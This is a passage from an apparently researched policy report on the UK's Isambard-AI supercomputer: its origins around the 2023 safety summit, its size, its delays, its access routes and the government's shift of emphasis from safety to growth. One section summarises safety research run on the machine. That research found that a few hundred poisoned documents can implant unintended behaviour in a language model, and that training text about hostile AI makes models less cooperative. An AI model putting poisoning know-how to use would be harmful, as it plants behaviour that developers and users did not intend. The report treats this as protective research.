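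AISI might have had a different kind of influence, over other people's projects. In *Take back CTRL*, an early 2024 article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, O'Malley reported that the institute would help approve projects on Isambard-AI and be able to examine the code they ran. This would have partly met Whittlestone and colleagues' request for conditional access. But O'Malley added that nobody had yet worked out the details, and the published terms give AISI no such role. They allow the university to pass information about projects to UKRI and government authorities, which is much weaker oversight.

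### Did the summit shape the project?

In *Node to Node*, a 2026 podcast from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, the host Claire Thorne recalled the Bletchley Park summit as a turning point, where Isambard-AI and several later British AI projects had their origins. On this view, the government built a larger machine because it wanted something impressive to announce. Alternatively, officials may already have had a science project under way, and the summit gave them a chance to publicise it.

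The dates rule out the simplest version of Thorne's account. The project was under way by July, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say DSIT asked for a 5-megawatt system before ministers named the machine on 13 September. The machine's size was therefore largely settled by then, so events in the seven weeks before the summit don't explain why Bristol got more than 3,000 GPUs.

Officials could easily have had the summit in mind when they decided on the size of the machine. Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a summit, before anyone had asked the supercomputer centres for proposals. DSIT was preparing the summit in the same weeks that it asked Bristol for a bigger machine, and Donelan was responsible for both.

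The account given by the project's leader, McIntosh-Smith, neither supports nor refutes this version. In *Building Isambard-AI*, written in early 2025, he recalled that officials first checked the university's proposal and then asked, "If money was no object, what's your limit?" He did not mention the summit, but he was describing what officials asked for and may not have known why they wanted it.

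The delivery dates in the grant are slightly better evidence for an ordinary spending project. DSIT expected the first 168 GPUs to be running by 31 March 2024, the last day of the government's financial year, and the main machine by 30 September. DSIT was in a hurry, but it needed only an announcement for the November 2023 summit, and these deadlines were for working computers.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues credit the summit with some influence on the machine's purpose, but they attribute its size only to the government's request. They write that ministers announced the system shortly before the summit and that safety and trustworthiness research is "hence" a priority for the AIRR.

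Safety could also have influenced the project through the Taskforce, whether or not there was a summit. The Taskforce claimed on 30 October that it had helped DSIT and the university set up Isambard-AI. In September, Hogarth had credited Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher before the Taskforce grew, with real influence on its investments in AI safety. The university's procurement notice lists supporting the Taskforce among the machine's purposes. Before the Taskforce became AISI on 2 November, UKRI had drafted grant terms with safety research at the top. Safety was therefore more than a line press officers added for the summit. But the Taskforce did not say how it had helped, and nothing it published shows that it asked for more GPUs.

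The published documents suggest that ministers had a science and innovation project that already included some safety work, and that they made safety its main public justification when the summit came. Finding out whether the summit or the Taskforce also made the machine bigger would require the business case and the advice ministers received in late August and early September 2023, neither of which seems to be public. The change of emphasis is weak evidence of their motives, because ministers would have had reason to talk about safety at Bletchley Park whether they were sincerely worried about AI or only wanted good publicity.

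## What happened to the promises of 2023: size, timing, users and control

### More chips than the Review asked for

In August 2023, when the press was reporting a £100 million budget for the AIRR, an official told the *Guardian* that the sum was far too low. HPE's later contract was worth about £211 million with VAT for 5,448 GPUs, or nearly £39,000 for each GPU and its share of the rest of the system. At that price, £100 million would have bought roughly 2,600 GPUs, not far short of the Review's target of 3,000. Calling the budget far too low therefore implied that the target was much too low as well.

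Ministers bought 80 per cent more GPUs than the Review had proposed, but the companies' machines grew much faster. The Review's 3,000 GPUs would have been a seventh of the 21,400 chips that Meta used in 2022. Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* Isambard-AI has a fortieth of that number.

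McIntosh-Smith told Olson, "You can still build something that's good enough". That is true for a bank that wants to summarise its own reports, but less true for training language models like those at the forefront of AI, which ministers claimed in September 2023 the machine could do.

Isambard-AI does better in the TOP500, the twice-yearly world ranking of supercomputers. It ranked 11th in November 2025 and 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026), written for the news service Research Agenda. But operators enter the ranking voluntarily, and AI companies have little reason to submit their largest machines. The ranking also uses the 64-bit Linpack test, so it is a poor guide to how Isambard-AI compares with other machines for AI work.

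The government now plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn would be about 129,000, well below the number Anthropic already has in Tennessee. The actual number will probably be smaller, because each newer chip does more work. Emma Hindley, the official in charge of public compute, said in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's 2026 podcast that the expansion would include a cloud system and another very large machine. McIntosh-Smith would like to build one in Bristol, where his team has a way to get 50 megawatts of power next to the present site, ten times what Isambard-AI has.

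### Late, but quick for a supercomputer

In 2023 the machine was publicly due in summer 2024, and the grant set a deadline of 30 September 2024. The full machine opened in July 2025, more than nine months after that deadline. In *Artificial Intelligence: Research*, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) gave Parliament official capacity figures for three dates.

| Date | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
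|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Under construction | About 400 Intel chips, for early users and testing |
| July 2025 | 5,448 Nvidia chips | 1,024 Intel chips |
| April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Narayan did not mention the first 168 GPUs, which were due in March 2024. At least one project started before the official opening. Researchers from University College London used Isambard-AI to train UK-LLM, a language model meant to handle Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and British case law better than foreign models do.

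The consultancy London Economics, which evaluated the AIRR for the government, nevertheless called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", according to Salmon. It was comparing the AIRR with other government infrastructure, which usually takes many years. Bristol took 23 months from DSIT's first call to the full opening, while ARCHER2 opened 18 months behind schedule. The problem seems to have been unrealistic original deadlines for Isambard-AI rather than slow work. McIntosh-Smith remembered only "lots of little snags".

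Even so, delay matters more for a supercomputer than for most buildings. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, explains in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that these machines often need replacing after about five years and that newer ones continually overtake them. ARCHER2 would have ranked 13th in the world had it opened on time in May 2020, but it ranked 22nd when it opened.

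The next expansion also seems to have been late. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that £36 million would expand Dawn sixfold by spring. In late April Dawn still had 1,024 chips. On 15 October UKRI replaced Dawn on one of its application routes with Zenith, a Cambridge machine built with the chipmaker AMD. Zenith appears to be the promised expansion.

### A machine before a plan

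DSIT and UKRI drew up a proposal for an exascale computer in Edinburgh, which shared a budget line with Isambard-AI. The government cancelled it in 2024 because of what the National Audit Office calls "short-term affordability challenges". Isambard-AI was already under construction by then. The Labour government and its Conservative predecessor have argued at length about whether the money for the Edinburgh computer had ever been allocated. Both could find support in the 2023 Budget, because its £900 million was conditional.

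A different national supercomputer is now due in Edinburgh. DSIT has set aside £750 million to build it and run it for five years, but it will reach exascale only in the best case. The auditors expected it to be switched on in December 2027, at least 13 months after ARCHER2 was due to close. UKRI hopes to reduce the effects of this gap by providing a few smaller systems and giving priority to researchers who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. The procurement was still under way in autumn 2026, and EPCC (2026) hoped to begin the service in the first quarter of 2028.

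Even that date depends on electricity, because new grid connections can take several years. Edinburgh can meet it only because its university had already paid for a 30-megawatt supply. Similarly, Bristol got Isambard-AI because it already had 5 megawatts available at a car park. In both cities, an earlier decision made for other purposes mattered more than national planning.

Government reviews in 2021 and 2023, the second of them Ghahramani's, had asked ministers to publish a plan for replacing old machines and to coordinate the rest. The National Audit Office found that the government did not address these recommendations until July 2025, when it published the UK Compute Roadmap. Isambard-AI opened the same month, so ministers had chosen, paid for and built the country's largest public AI computer before they had a published strategy for it. There is a case for that order, since a machine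 planned with more care might have been shelved, as the exascale computer was.

### Who gets the time

Use grew quickly once the machine opened. Narayan counted more than 350 active projects in January 2026. By mid-2026 the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing had up to 4,000 users and about 1,000 projects, and McIntosh-Smith described the machine as full all the time. According to Olson, about three quarters of the machine's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, most of them small or medium-sized.

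Most applicants use one of several routes, which differ mainly in size. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), describes three. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes a fourth, AI Open Access, which is much larger and covers some of the same work as the Innovator route. The Innovator route closed to applications in January 2026.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time allowed | Equivalent on the whole machine |
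|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 9 to 28 hours |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 9 hours to 11 days |

The last column divides each award by 5,448 to show how long it would last on the whole machine, though in practice nobody takes over the whole machine for two hours. A Gateway user could run four or five GPUs continuously for three months, which is enough to test software or fine-tune a small model. The AIRR can now also support projects of a size that the Review's panel said Britain could not. The largest Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, exceeds both the 850,000 for the chemistry project that had to go to Germany and the roughly 1.1 million that BLOOM took, and each of Isambard-AI's GPUs does more work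 than an A100.

The evidence of demand has the same weakness as in 2023. Applicants to some calls have asked for ten times the computing time available, but they don't have to pay for it. In a May 2026 survey, 87 per cent of users said they could not have done their work without free access. That is more informative, but people are unlikely to call a valuable free service unnecessary. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that charging would price out some socially valuable projects.

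A forecast by the consultancy Technopolis, also commissioned by the government, is harder to use. Salmon reports that it puts demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 GPU-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031. He also reports that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current British demand for advanced compute. The two figures can't be measuring demand in the same way, because Isambard-AI's GPUs are similar to the H100 and their roughly 48 million hours a year are only about 0.15 per cent of the lower estimate. The 15 per cent probably comes from Technopolis's survey of users, in which existing users of national facilities were over-represented.

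### Safety research on the machine

AISI has used Isambard-AI. In the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, Claire Thorne picked out two of its projects, both about pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

One was a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developers did not intend. The researchers found that a few hundred documents were enough, though many people had assumed it would take a large share of the training data. This means far more people could carry out the attack.

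The other project studied how examples of AI in the training text affect a model's behaviour. Hindley explained that a model trained on stories of machines like the Terminator tends to become less cooperative and less helpful to people, while one trained on examples of helpful AI tends to become more so. If that holds for the largest models, developers could improve a model's behaviour by choosing its training text, before they begin to correct it.

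These projects are the best evidence for the case ministers made in 2023. They depend on repeated training, which an API does not allow, and they do not need any company's secret parameters. But they differ from the independent testing of companies' models that the Taskforce was set up to do, and Anthropic was a partner in one of the projects.

AISI's share of the machine's time is unknown. The public figures break down time by type of user, not by purpose, so they don't show how much goes to safety research by AISI or anyone else. Olson's split of three quarters for academics and one quarter for companies leaves almost nothing for government bodies, so either AISI's share is small or its joint projects count as academic.

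The larger public route, Open Access, does not favour safety researchers outside government. UKRI lists six priority areas for it: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety project would have to qualify under the first, which includes new algorithms and software tools. The smaller Gateway route is more open to safety work. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives algorithms that resist attack, explain their decisions or detect bias as examples of suitable topics. But a Gateway award is at most 10,000 GPU-hours, with a one-off top-up of at most half as much again, which is too little for repeated training of large models.

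### From safety to growth

In November 2023 ministers introduced Isambard-AI as a way to analyse the safety of advanced models. When an MP asked in January 2026 what plans the department had for the machine, Narayan answered that the government wanted compute to support innovations that would "deliver growth and opportunity". Six days later Lloyd repeated the sentence to the Lords. She also mentioned personalised medicine, climate modelling and more efficient public services, but neither minister mentioned AI safety.

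Officials describe the machine in the same way. Hindley gave two reasons the government made it a priority: faster scientific progress and the economic growth that follows. Applicants to the Gateway route must explain how their project supports the industrial strategy, the government's missions or another policy priority. AI safety is not one of the missions, which include safer streets and clean energy.

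Safety remained an aim, though a less prominent one. In February 2025 the government hired London Economics for £265,000 to assess whether the AIRR had met its objectives, and the Contracts Finder (2025) notice lists greater scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and, last, "safer AI". The consultants were also asked to examine what had gone well and badly in delivery. They started five months before Isambard-AI fully opened, and their contract ran to March 2026, so they could study the set-up closely but had less than a year of full operation to judge.

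The government has since published the evaluation. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects, that the vast majority of surveyed users thought access was worth the effort, and that about two fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that this was changing. A companion report estimated that Britain's public spending on AI compute returned about £6 for every £1 spent. Salmon's account includes no finding on whether the machine has made AI safer. That would be hard to establish so early, and a user survey is a poor way to do it because most of the benefit of safety research should go to people who never use the machine.

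Since 2025 the argument that Britain needs AI which no foreign government can switch off has also become prominent. It gained force in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's advanced models. McIntosh-Smith now calls sovereignty one of the driving forces behind Isambard-AI, although Thorne said in the same conversation that two or three years earlier "we weren't even talking about sovereignty". The word may be new, but the Review had already said that Britain lacked the agency to steer frontier AI.

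One result is a separate access channel for start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, a government venture fund. Another company on the machine, Cosine, is training a language model partly on British data and plans to offer it to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. The published grant terms ban commercial use, but the access routes presumably comply because they cover research and early development, before a product reaches the market.

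### What applicants have to promise

Whittlestone and colleagues wanted projects that asked for more compute to show they would use it responsibly or accept outside review. UKRI's rules contain a weak version of this. UKRI doesn't ask Gateway applicants a separate question about ethics, but it scores Open Access applicants partly on "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and how they will manage them.

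The resemblance is limited. The same published criterion applies to proposals for 50,000 GPU-hours and for 1.4 million, and it covers research ethics in general. Other applicants review the proposals, each scoring up to five from a different pool. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery when there isn't enough computing time for every good one. A joint team from UKRI and DSIT makes the final decision. UKRI gives AISI no part in this process, although O'Malley reported in 2024 that AISI would help approve projects. Successful applicants receive further terms with their offer letters, and those terms could include stricter conditions.

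The lack of a special rule for large projects may not matter much for general-purpose models. Anthropic's chips in Tennessee deliver 1.4 million GPU-hours in less than six and a half hours, so nobody is likely to build a dangerous frontier model with an AIRR award. Specialised systems like the one in GovAI's drug-discovery example are more worrying, and medicine and engineering biology are priority areas. For such projects, the content of the research is a better sign of danger than the project's size, and catching a problem depends heavily on whether rival applicants notice it.

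Through UKRI and DSIT, the government can still pause any Open Access project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". This partly backs up the 2023 promise of priority access, because AISI could in principle displace other users in an emergency. But the rule does not mention AISI or safety, and ministers could equally use it for a start-up or a pandemic.

The critics had also wanted the AIRR to give academics access to the companies' frontier models. The current access routes offer only computing time. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing plans to add an inference service that would let users query models already running on Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith spoke of "a range of different models" without naming any. These will presumably be models that anyone can download, unless an AI company agrees to install its best model in Bristol.
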